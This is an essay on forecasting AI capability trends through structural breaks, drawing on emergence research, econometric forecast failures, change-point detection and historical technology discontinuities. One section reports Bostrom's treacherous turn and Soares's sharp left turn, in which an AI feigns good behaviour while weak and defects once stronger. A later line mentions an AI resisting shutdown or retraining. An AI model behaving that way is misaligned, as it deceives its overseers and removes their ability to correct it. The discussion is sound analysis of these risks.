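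Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used saved versions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, from ten training runs for each size. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. This jump happened at a different time in each run and, on average, earlier in larger models, while it never happened in some small models.

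The jump coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied up to 16 of the most important patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the ability. A change of metric cannot explain this result, because probability is a continuous score and the intervention identifies a cause. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the main tests involve predicting one token on one example.

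By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) compared published scores for thousands of models on twelve benchmarks. According to Berti and colleagues, none of the benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues describe. Both findings can be right, because if a benchmark draws on a hundred skills that each appear abruptly at a different scale, the average score still rises smoothly. A combined index such as the ECI would smooth the jumps further.

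The reverse can also happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which many parts of a model changed gradually but their combined effect was sudden. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that nobody yet knows which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's workings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) draws on complexity science. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, it argues that no performance curve can settle whether an ability is emergent, because calling it emergent requires finding the internal mechanism that produces it.

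### When the consequences are all-or-nothing

The work on metrics shows that a jump in a pass-or-fail score is not, by itself, evidence that the process behind AI progress has changed. Before concluding that it has, a forecaster should check whether a continuous score also jumps, whether the small models were tested on enough questions to show partial success, and whether the jump appears only because no models of intermediate size were tested.

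Smooth improvement in an AI system can still have abrupt consequences. A payment either reaches the right account or doesn't, and a proof with one false step is not a proof. For such tasks, exact match measures what users get, and they may not care about partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds. An employer might have every result checked while an agent succeeds 37% of the time, and stop checking at 90%. The employer's reliance on the agent would then jump even though the agent's per-step reliability had risen gradually.

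A smooth metric also doesn't show where a threshold lies. Wei and colleagues' loss curves showed that small models were improving, but couldn't be used to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply. The calculation in the 100-step example works because the number of steps and the scoring rule are known, but for a project such as a month of AI research, nobody knows how many steps matter or which errors are fatal.

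Researchers have made some progress in predicting when new abilities will emerge. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Snell and colleagues (2024), which found that extra training on a task makes the ability to do it appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of extra training, they could use small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models with up to four times the compute. Training compute for leading models grows four- to sixfold a year, so the method would give roughly nine to twelve months of notice if it works on those models. It also requires knowing which ability to test for.

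### When good behaviour stops being a guide

Even if the safety record so far shows that more capable AI systems behave better, that relation may stop holding, so extending it may not correctly predict how still more capable systems will behave.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines people reasoning this way. In his scenario, self-driving cars have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and military robots hit their intended targets more precisely. People who warned of disaster have been wrong several times, so few still listen to them. Developers test a more general system in a closed environment, and it cooperates and shows good judgement. But Bostrom argues that the relation may reverse: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this reversal a *treacherous turn*.

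An AI with aims other than the intended ones may behave well while it is too weak to gain from anything else, then change its behaviour once it is stronger. Behaviour can also change without any pretence or change of goal. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it behaves as intended. Once it is intelligent enough, it realises that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

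Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts a similar break, which he calls the *sharp left turn*, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects AI systems at some point to become good at tasks far beyond those they were trained on, but he thinks their alignment, meaning their pursuit of what people want, will not carry over to those tasks. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because these helped them do so. When their descendants became able to reason about almost anything, they didn't adopt reproduction as their overriding aim, and they invented condoms to prevent pregnancy.

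Soares expects the difference because he thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, which is useful for nearly every goal, while nothing comparable pulls a system towards one particular goal. He therefore expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn and to create a false sense of security.

A clean record before the turn is no evidence against Soares's forecast, just as the turkey's safe days are no evidence against its scheduled slaughter. Soares anticipates the objection that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn might too, though he can't specify those thresholds in advance. He concedes that sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient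 property of his model. This also leaves people who don't already share his theory with little evidence by which to judge it.

The theory is contested. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, presents the opposing argument that alignment carries over further than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and it reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

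Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that the record should count for more than Bostrom and Soares allow. He points out that models such as GPT-4 are general, understand what an off-switch is, and can explain what would happen if someone used it on them. By default they still let people shut them down, and they do what people ask without seeking power. Bostrom's main explanation for good behaviour in a dangerous system is that it is biding its time, and Barnett sees no sign that these models are. He argues that people who expected such behaviour to be difficult to achieve should now think alignment easier than they did, though he doesn't claim it is solved.

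Critics reply that GPT-4 could hardly pursue long-term goals, so it was not the kind of system the warnings were about. Bostrom's second route also allows a model to be sincerely helpful now and dangerous later. Barnett accepts that these models had little ability to act on their own, but predicts that as models become more able to do so over the next few years, they will remain about as easy to correct. Researchers can test that prediction by measuring how often later agents misbehave, although such measurements cannot rule out a turn at some higher level of ability.

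How much a clean record should change someone's view depends on how likely trouble was to appear early. Suppose someone thinks good behaviour is as likely to fail in more capable systems as to carry over to them. If the theory that it will fail implies that no trouble could be visible yet, a clean record leaves the probability of later failure at 50%. If the theory implies a 30% chance of visible trouble by now, a clean record lowers that probability to about 41%, and if it implies a 90% chance, to about 9%. Barnett's argument is therefore strong against theories that make early trouble very likely, but has no force against theories that rule it out.

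A break without warning also requires unusual conditions. A system that behaves well only because it is weak would have to judge its own weakness correctly from the start, and systems of middling ability misjudge many things. Some would probably misbehave before they could do great harm. People would then see that the relation between capability and good behaviour was weakening while they could still act, much as a saturating curve falls below its forecast before it flattens.

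People would still have to interpret the warning correctly. Bostrom's scenario includes early accidents, such as a driverless truck that hits oncoming traffic and a military drone that fires on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, and in the debate that follows, one camp concludes that the systems need to be smarter.

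## What happens to a forecast when the trend breaks

Economic series break often, so economists have had to learn what a break does to a forecast. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* describes the record of their models as "littered with forecast failures" and adds that naive methods have often beaten them. The naive methods have done so even though only the models contain information about causes.

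The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry traced most of the failures to one kind of break, a shift in the average level of a series. Other faults do less harm, as Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) explain in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*. A model that leaves out a relevant cause makes larger errors, but they cancel out on average as long as the economy keeps working in the same way. Errors stop cancelling when the average moves. Suppose a country's growth has averaged 3% a year and falls to an average of 1%. Anyone who still forecasts 3%, even from a perfect description of the old economy, will be two points too high on average until they change the estimate.

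The shift can be in the average of a growth rate. When a time horizon switches from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, its average growth rate rises, so the slope of the horizon's trend changes.

Many economic models make matters worse because they assume that a series returns to its old average. Suppose a model expects growth to close half the gap to 3% each year, but growth has settled at 0%. The model forecasts 1.5% every year, which is always too high. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, plot successive forecasts of American GDP around the recession of 2008. The forecasts keep heading back towards the old path while GDP keeps falling, so their lines stick out from the curve like a hedgehog's spines.

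### Forecasts that recover quickly

The remedy is to give the latest observations priority over the old average. Intercept correction does this by adding the most recent error to the next forecast. If a model predicted 3% growth and actual growth was 1%, the forecaster subtracts two percentage points from the model's next prediction. Differencing instead replaces the long-run average with the latest growth rate. If a time horizon began to double faster and the data had no noise, a forecaster using differencing would be wrong once and then forecast at the new rate.

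Castle and colleagues tested these methods on British GDP growth from the start of 2008 to mid-2011, forecasting one quarter ahead. Forecasts from a standard model that predicts annual growth from past growth were too high by 1.1 percentage points on average. Intercept correction cut that bias to 0.1 points and the typical error from 1.6 points to 1.0. Repeating the last growth figure also removed most of the bias but left the typical error at 1.6. The fitted model therefore still held useful information once intercept correction stopped its forecasts from returning to the old average.

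Castle and colleagues compare the correction to insurance, since it protects against a break but makes forecasts less accurate in years without one. They found no shift in average British unemployment between 2009 and 2014, and over that period the correction raised one model's typical error from 0.9 to 1.1 points. The latest observation is partly noise, and a method that reacts to it carries that noise into the next forecast.

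The usual link between output and unemployment also broke. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in British output took unemployment from 7% to 10%. In 2008–9, output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. A forecaster relying on the earlier link would have expected far more job losses. A relation from growth theory, in which unemployment depends on the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate, produced better forecasts. It had held fairly steadily for 150 years and continued to hold through the recession. This is a success for theory, although the forecasts ran only one year ahead.

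All these methods work only after the break. Castle and Hendry point out that no known method protects a forecast against a shift that comes after the forecast.

### When people change their behaviour

A fitted relation can also change because people act differently when conditions change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An economic model summarises the decisions of people and firms, which depend on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, so it also changes the relations that economists fitted under the old policy.

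One of Lucas's examples is the curve that linked high unemployment to low inflation. A seller whose price rises cannot tell at first whether people want more of her goods or all prices are rising, so she produces a little more in case demand has grown. Data from a period of steady average inflation will therefore show higher output whenever prices rise unusually fast. But if the government permanently raises inflation to get that extra output, sellers come to expect the higher inflation and production returns to its usual path.

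Lucas also roughly calculates the effect of an investment tax credit. If firms expect the credit to last about a year and then be unavailable for about five, they hurry to use it. Its effect is then about 4.5 times as large as it would be if firms treated the credit as permanent, as earlier researchers had assumed.

Lucas considers the problem only occasionally important for short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters already adjust their models as errors appear. He considers it fundamental for comparing policies.

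Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, doubts that changed behaviour explains the forecast failures. In a simulated economy, he reversed three of the four coefficients that described how two variables responded to their own past, while keeping their averages the same. Standard tests detected this large break in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Shifts in averages ruin forecasts, and they are much easier to detect. But a break that leaves averages unchanged can still mislead a government. In the simulation, most of the estimated effects of an intervention changed sign with almost no warning in the data.

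A forecaster can usually extend the AI time-horizon trend by six months without considering how companies and governments will respond to it. But predicting how a legal limit on training compute would affect the time horizon requires considering how companies would respond to the limit. They would probably put more effort into algorithms that need less compute, so the past relation between compute and capability, which comes from a period without such a limit, may not hold.

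### Forecasts of recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, is a large test of forecasting through breaks. It covers growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts a year as a recession if a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%). The table shows how the average private-sector forecast changed.

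| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The IMF's own forecasts were almost as bad and usually wrong in the same places. In a separate count that included very small economies such as Nauru, the IMF had forecast fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they occurred (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

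Between April and October of the year before each recession, forecasters lowered 134 of the 153 forecasts. The cuts were too small, so the errors shrank gradually over about eighteen months. In the full sample, each point of revision over one winter tended to be followed by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the next October. If forecasters had absorbed all the news at once, the first revision would not have predicted the second. An and colleagues found no clear sign of this pattern within recession years, when forecasters revised faster, though still too little.

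The researchers suggest that forecasters may miss recessions because they lack the information to see them coming, fear for their reputation if they announce one that never arrives, or are slow to give up their existing views. Forecasters also missed booms, which a reluctance to announce recessions cannot explain. Even in December of a boom year, their growth figures were about 1.5 points too low.

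If 12% of years are recessions and nothing marks them out in advance, the best single forecast for every year is growth, even though a recession is always possible. The record shows that in the spring of the year before, the forecasters could barely tell the coming recession years from the others, but it doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. They had economic models and years of experience and weren't simply extending a line, yet their forecasts for recession years still started close to the average for all years.

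### How long a slope change stays hidden

Suppose a time horizon has doubled every seven months for years and then starts doubling every four. After t months, the old line gives t/7 doublings and the new regime gives t/4. The gap is

t/4 − t/7 = 3t/28 doublings

which reaches one full doubling after 9.3 months. Until then, the old forecast is wrong by less than a factor of two.

Scatter makes the gap harder to see. Individual models lie above or below any trend line, and Claude Opus 4.5 was about half a doubling above the extrapolation from o3. If that is a typical deviation, the gap takes almost five months after the break to grow as large as ordinary scatter. A single high point is weak evidence anyway because, as Castle and colleagues note, a break supported by only one data point looks exactly like a measurement error. The forecaster should follow the new point if the break is real but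 ignore it if it is a measurement error.

A change-point test adds up the evidence from several points. The best-known version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the bibliography *Change-Point Problems* traces to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The forecaster keeps a running total that starts at zero. For each new model, they add its distance above the old line, minus a small allowance for chance. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. If it passes a threshold chosen in advance, they conclude that the trend has changed. The reset keeps earlier evidence against a break from masking a later break, as TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* explains.

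The table applies the test to the change in doubling time from seven months to four. A new model comes out every two months, the allowance is 0.25 doublings and the threshold is 1.5. The scatter is invented. All figures except the months are in doublings.

| Months after the break | Gap due to the break | Scatter | Measured gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | +0.3 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
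| 4 | 0.43 | −0.6 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.64 | +0.4 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.86 | −0.2 | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.07 | +0.1 | 1.17 | 2.12 |

The second model happens to fall below the old trend line, which cancels the evidence from the first. The alarm comes in month 10, so the *detection lag*, the time from a break until it is detectable in the data, is ten months.

A threshold of 1 would have given the alarm two months earlier, but with more false alarms. If the scatter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the higher threshold produces a false alarm about once in 120 models, or every twenty years at this rate of release, and the lower one about once in 39 models, or every six and a half years. Forecasters can shorten the lag only by accepting more false alarms, getting more data, or getting less noisy data.

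Refitting the trend line can take longer still. *Structural Break Detection in Economic Time Series* warns that a model fitted to data from both sides of a break mixes two regimes. Suppose the series contains six years at the old rate and one at the new, with AI models spread evenly over time. A line through all seven years gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, close to the old seven months. A line through the last two years gives 5.1 months.

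A line fitted to the last year alone gives the correct doubling time of four months on average, but it uses only six models. With scatter of half a doubling, the uncertainty range is about 2.7 to 7.7 months, so the old rate is still possible. After two years in the new regime, the range narrows to between 3.4 and 4.8 months. A forecaster must therefore choose between a long window, which responds slowly to a change in trend, and a short one, which chance variation can easily distort.

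### When a late correction is too late

A lag of this length is tolerable for many purposes. The forecast is wrong by a factor of about two until the refitted line recovers. Someone who uses the time-horizon trend to decide when to hire testers or buy computers will be somewhat late but can then catch up. Most of the economists in the recession study also had roughly the right number by October.

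A forecaster detects a larger break sooner, but the forecast is further off by then. Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to one. The old trend line is a full doubling behind after about six weeks. If a new model comes out every two months and there is no scatter, the same CUSUM test raises the alarm at the second model, in month 4. By then the true horizon is eight times the forecast, compared with about twice the forecast when the alarm came for the slower change.

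Delays in testing and publication add to the problem. If results appear two months after a model's release, the slower change has reached 2.4 times the old forecast by the time anyone sees the alarm, and the faster one has reached 23 times. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments would be too slow if AI's largest effects arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, with systems that detect discontinuities.

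A temporary forecasting error becomes serious in two situations. The first is when the new regime causes harm before forecasters have adjusted to it. Safeguards built for the expected level of capability might be adequate for a system twice as capable but useless against one far beyond that. The second is when the break removes the chance to correct the forecast. Economists could revise their figures after a recession began, but the turkey, killed on day 1,001, could not revise anything. An AI system that resisted being shut down or retrained would be an example of the second situation.

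Refitting doesn't help with a threshold effect either, because the old line still fits.

### Putting a possible break into the forecast

A forecaster who can't predict a break can still allow for one. If today's best model has a time horizon of 10 hours and horizons double every four months, the trend gives 80 hours after a year, or three doublings.

Now add a 10% chance that the doubling time falls to one month halfway through the year. In that case the first six months bring one and a half doublings, to 28 hours, and the next six months bring six more:

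10 × 2^1.5 × 2^6 ≈ 1,810 hours

That is about eleven months of full-time work. The forecast now has two cases, 80 hours with a probability of 90% and 1,810 hours with a probability of 10%. The median is still 80 hours, because more than half the probability lies there. The mean is

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 1,810 ≈ 253 hours

The fast case accounts for 181 of those 253 hours, or about 70% of the mean. The median would stay at 80 hours even if the chance of a break rose to 40%. So a trend line can be the best central forecast available and still leave out most of what someone worried about very capable systems needs to know.

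An interval around the median may not help either. An 80% interval usually leaves out the most extreme 10% at each end, so a forecaster could report one correctly and still omit the fast case entirely. The interval's width also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the trend. Castle and Hendry show two forecasts of GDP from 1990 to 2030 with almost the same central path. One treats every departure from the line as temporary and has narrow intervals, while the other lets shocks accumulate and has very wide ones. The narrow intervals contained almost all the outcomes up to 2016, so the wide ones were not a better guide in that case. But intervals around a fixed line are narrow because the forecaster assumes the line will hold, so their narrowness is not evidence that it will.

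A run of years without a break in the trend is only weak evidence against a forecaster who allows for a small risk of one. If the chance of a break is 10% every year, there is a 35% chance of seeing none in ten years.

The mean depends heavily on when the break might come and on what the forecaster averages. If the 10% chance is spread evenly over the year instead of falling at the midpoint, the mean rises from 253 hours to about 730, because a break in the first weeks would leave almost the whole year for monthly doublings. If the forecaster averages the number of doublings instead of the hours, the result is 3.45 doublings, or 109 hours. The 253-hour mean is therefore not a prediction, and neither case comes close to it. Stating the two cases and their probabilities is usually more informative. Someone who needs to know whether AI will handle tasks of a working month (167 hours) within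 the year can then see that the chance is 10%, whereas the trend alone would have given almost no chance.

Sarma and colleagues propose using AI forecasts in a similar way. Defence planners prepare for events they consider unlikely if the consequences would be severe enough, and the researchers would plan for a rapid acceleration of AI on the same basis. But planners have to fund other plans too, so the probability of the fast case still matters. If that probability were one in ten thousand, the fast case would add less than a fifth of an hour to the mean.

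### Where the 10% would come from

The time-horizon series can no more supply this number than the turkey's feedings could, so the forecaster needs another source.

One way to forecast a break is from its causes. Castle and colleagues set demanding conditions for this. The break must be predictable, and relevant information must exist and be available in time. The forecaster's model must already use that information, there must be a workable way to choose the model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. They distinguish information about ordinary movements from information about what drives breaks, such as new laws or wars in economics, which may lie outside the usual statistics. For AI, one candidate is the share of AI research done by AI systems. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should revise long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that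 research, or if systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

A causal account has to give a probability and a speed, which takes several uncertain steps. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AI takes over most AI research within six months, a 50% chance that the loop gain passes 1 if that happens, and a 50% chance, given both, that each round is short enough for monthly doublings. Multiplying the three gives 10%. A second forecaster who halves each estimate gets 1.25%, and the mean falls from about 250 hours to about 100. The median, which people usually quote, is 80 hours for both forecasters and so doesn't show their disagreement.

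The other source is a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which a break occurred. For recessions it is easy to find. Across a sample of 63 countries, 12% of years were recession years, so someone who knew nothing about the state of an economy could have given a 12% chance of recession every year and been right on average, though they could not have predicted which years those would be. AI has no comparable set of past breaks. The closest substitute is how often steady progress in other technologies has given way to a sudden jump.

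## How often technologies jump, and whether AI belongs with them

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) attempts to count such jumps. The research group, which studies how AI might develop, collected records of 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. It last revised its results substantially in 2020.

The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new design reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They noted every jump of ten years or more, and judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to depart clearly from it.

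They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, and 39 of those were at least a century. Only 14 of the 39 were clear departures from the trend, and ten events caused them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
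| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
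| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The jumps equal so many years of earlier progress partly because that progress was so slow. Before 1987 the record temperature for superconductors had risen by 0.41 degrees a year, so a jump equal to 140 years of progress at that rate was about 57 degrees. Progress then sped up to 5.7 degrees a year, and at that rate the same gain takes ten years.

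### Why the count is an upper bound

AI Impacts asked for suggestions of inventions that had caused jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then looked for measures that each might have affected. Twelve of the 38 trends it studied (32%) had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. A random sample of technologies would probably have fewer, so the researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound. They may also have missed some jumps, because they studied some trends only over short periods.

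Large, clear jumps were rare even in these promising trends. On average, a trend had about one per thousand years, and such jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress.

But the bound applies only to jumps of this size, which are enormous in a fast-moving field. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. In the earlier example, where the doubling time falls from four months to one halfway through the year, the horizon ends the year only 18 months ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a jump, so the rarity of century-long jumps should do little to reassure someone worried about a break of that kind.

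### Smooth records and changes of slope

Two of the cases without a jump come from AI. The rating of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever gaining ten years' worth of progress at once. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned the field towards deep learning, also didn't cut the error rate by ten years' worth of progress. The AlexNet result is only weak evidence that progress was smooth, because the researchers had just two earlier years of contest results to compare it with. But it does show that a method can transform a field without a jump of that size in the field's main measure.

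In several other trends, the more lasting change was in the slope. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. Flight speed records rose by 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year after that. Katja Grace, who led the work, thinks the same happened with the pyramids. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, and then five pyramids, starting with the Pyramid of Djoser, raised the record to 146.5 metres in about a century (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Looking for slope changes rather than jumps might therefore have produced a different count.

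### Jumps that someone could have seen coming

Some of the ten events came from steady progress that the measure didn't capture. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 mph, which would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the ocean. By 1919, planes had improved so much that the first to cross without stopping was about four times as fast as the best liner.

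The intercontinental missile is a purer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts fast enough. Grace puts the minimum for the shortest crossing at about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any plane at the time. Someone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have predicted the jump and its approximate size. They would have needed the trend in rocket speed and some physics to connect it to the record for crossing the Atlantic. Neither the history of transatlantic crossings nor a general theory of technology would have been enough.

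### A looser survey

Another survey, by a forecaster, avoids AI Impacts' selection problem but is less rigorous. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged each one, mostly from its Wikipedia entry. He found a discontinuity in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. He called the discontinuity big in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%).

These judgements need to be adjusted downward because AI Impacts had stricter standards. The forecaster assumed that about a third of his 12 technologies would meet them, which leaves 4 of 50, or 8%. A small check on this assumption is possible because AI Impacts also studied seven of the technologies he considered plausibly big. Three of those passed, and using that share instead gives about 10%.

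Among technologies with a big discontinuity, excluding printing, the first one came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. That suggests an annual chance of about 1% for a technology that will jump at some point, and about 0.1% for one picked at random. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, clear jump to 30%, and the annual chance to 2% if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. Most of the final figure comes from this adjustment, which he admitted he had no principled way of making.

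### How well simple trends have forecast

Researchers can use hindcasting to measure how much jumps reduce the accuracy of forecasts, since counting the jumps doesn't show this. They pick a past date, fit a trend to the data from before it, and compare the forecast with what followed.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

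The two laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially too. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while total production doubles every five years. Cost then falls by 41% with each doubling, so both laws fit the same data. If production growth slowed, Moore's law would still predict a 10% annual fall in cost, while Wright's law would predict a slower one. It would then matter which law was closer to the real cause, but Nagy and colleagues had few cases of falling production with which to test this. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so switching between them gives a forecaster little protection against a break in the trend.

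Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, also estimated how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In their basic model, each year's cost depends on the last:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and each shock shifts the path permanently. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K, and the forecaster estimates μ from m past changes, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

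K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the accumulation of new shocks. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and it dominates in the long run. With five past changes, the typical error is about 3K five years ahead and 10K twenty years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on 53 technologies, and the errors fitted the expected pattern well once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. Their data contain several clear breaks in trend that they didn't model, so their hindcast errors include the effects of those breaks. They concluded that breaks occur but are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Experts' greater knowledge of a technology had not obviously made their forecasts better. For several decades, for example, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

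This is good evidence for trend extrapolation in general, but the samples are biased toward steady technologies. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken data in the same unit, so one that changed beyond recognition would have dropped out. Both studies also measured cost, whereas most of AI Impacts' jumps were in performance. Farmer and Lafond note that computer progress has accelerated over long periods, which suggests that a constant rate may be a good approximation for only about 50 years.

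Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared trend forecasts with expert forecasts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. For six energy technologies, they checked experts' past cost forecasts against actual costs in 2019, and did the same for forecasts from the same period made with Moore's and Wright's laws. The trend forecasts had medians closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the trend methods did.

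However, nearly every forecast by either method was too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues suspect that policy, social and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector. If so, both trend extrapolation and the experts missed the change, but extrapolation was more accurate. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the climate research centre CMCC, Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, warns that the study covers a single period and technologies whose costs move together. The six cases therefore provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

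Experts' knowledge of causes may be more useful for choosing a reference class of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for technologies too new to have a trend. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, and the forecaster then uses the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. When researchers checked the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

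### Changes of growth rate in the world economy

Economic history has had a few slope changes on a much larger scale. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three growth rates, for hunting, farming and industry. Each rate was roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, and output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another change might come within a century, after which output would double in days rather than years.

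These changes are extremely rare when measured in years but not when measured in economic growth, since a few-hundredfold increase in output is only about eight doublings. Which measure is right depends on what causes the changes, and two transitions are too few to settle that. The output figures for early periods are also rough reconstructions. Still, the history counts against the view that the growth of the whole economy is too broad a trend to break, because a forecaster in 1700 extrapolating from a perfect record of farming economies would have missed the shift to industry.

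### Is AI like other technologies?

In late 2021 Christiano, Yudkowsky and several colleagues debated what such histories imply for AI. Christiano argued that an invention usually takes a great deal of work before it is useful, and that the more it would be worth, the more people work on it. In a crowded and valuable field, others have therefore already found most of the easy improvements, and few large secrets remain. He thinks the Wright brothers could get ahead because their machine had little commercial value at first, so hardly anyone else was trying. Aircraft became important only after an industry had spent decades improving them. He expects progress in AI to become less jumpy as more people and money enter the field.

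Several of AI Impacts' ten events fit this account. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun frightened Parisians but had little other military use. The Atlantic telegraph seems to have depended heavily on the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field. But competition did not prevent a jump in the transatlantic speed record, which liner companies had competed over for about eighty years before an aeroplane broke it. Competition removes the easy gains that people in a field know how to look for, and this jump came from outside the field.

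Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's conclusion needs more premises. If powerful AI takes $100 billion of investment, progress will be gradual only if several companies spend $10 billion first and that amount already buys much of the benefit. He also said that core research teams often work badly above about 50 people, so more money may not produce many more good ideas. The premise about what $10 billion buys matters most. If ability rises smoothly with spending, a company that spends a tenth as much will have a weaker but useful system, but if there is a threshold, it may have very little. We can't tell which is true from the size of the industry.

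Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that if one technology in 20 has had a sudden large effect, a new one should be given about a 5% chance of having one until something sets it apart. He saw nothing in AI that did. People don't expect anything special to happen when a bridge first exceeds ten metres, he argued, so someone who thinks human-level intelligence is a turning point has to explain why. The 5% was only an illustration, but it is not far below the 8% to 10% from the looser survey.

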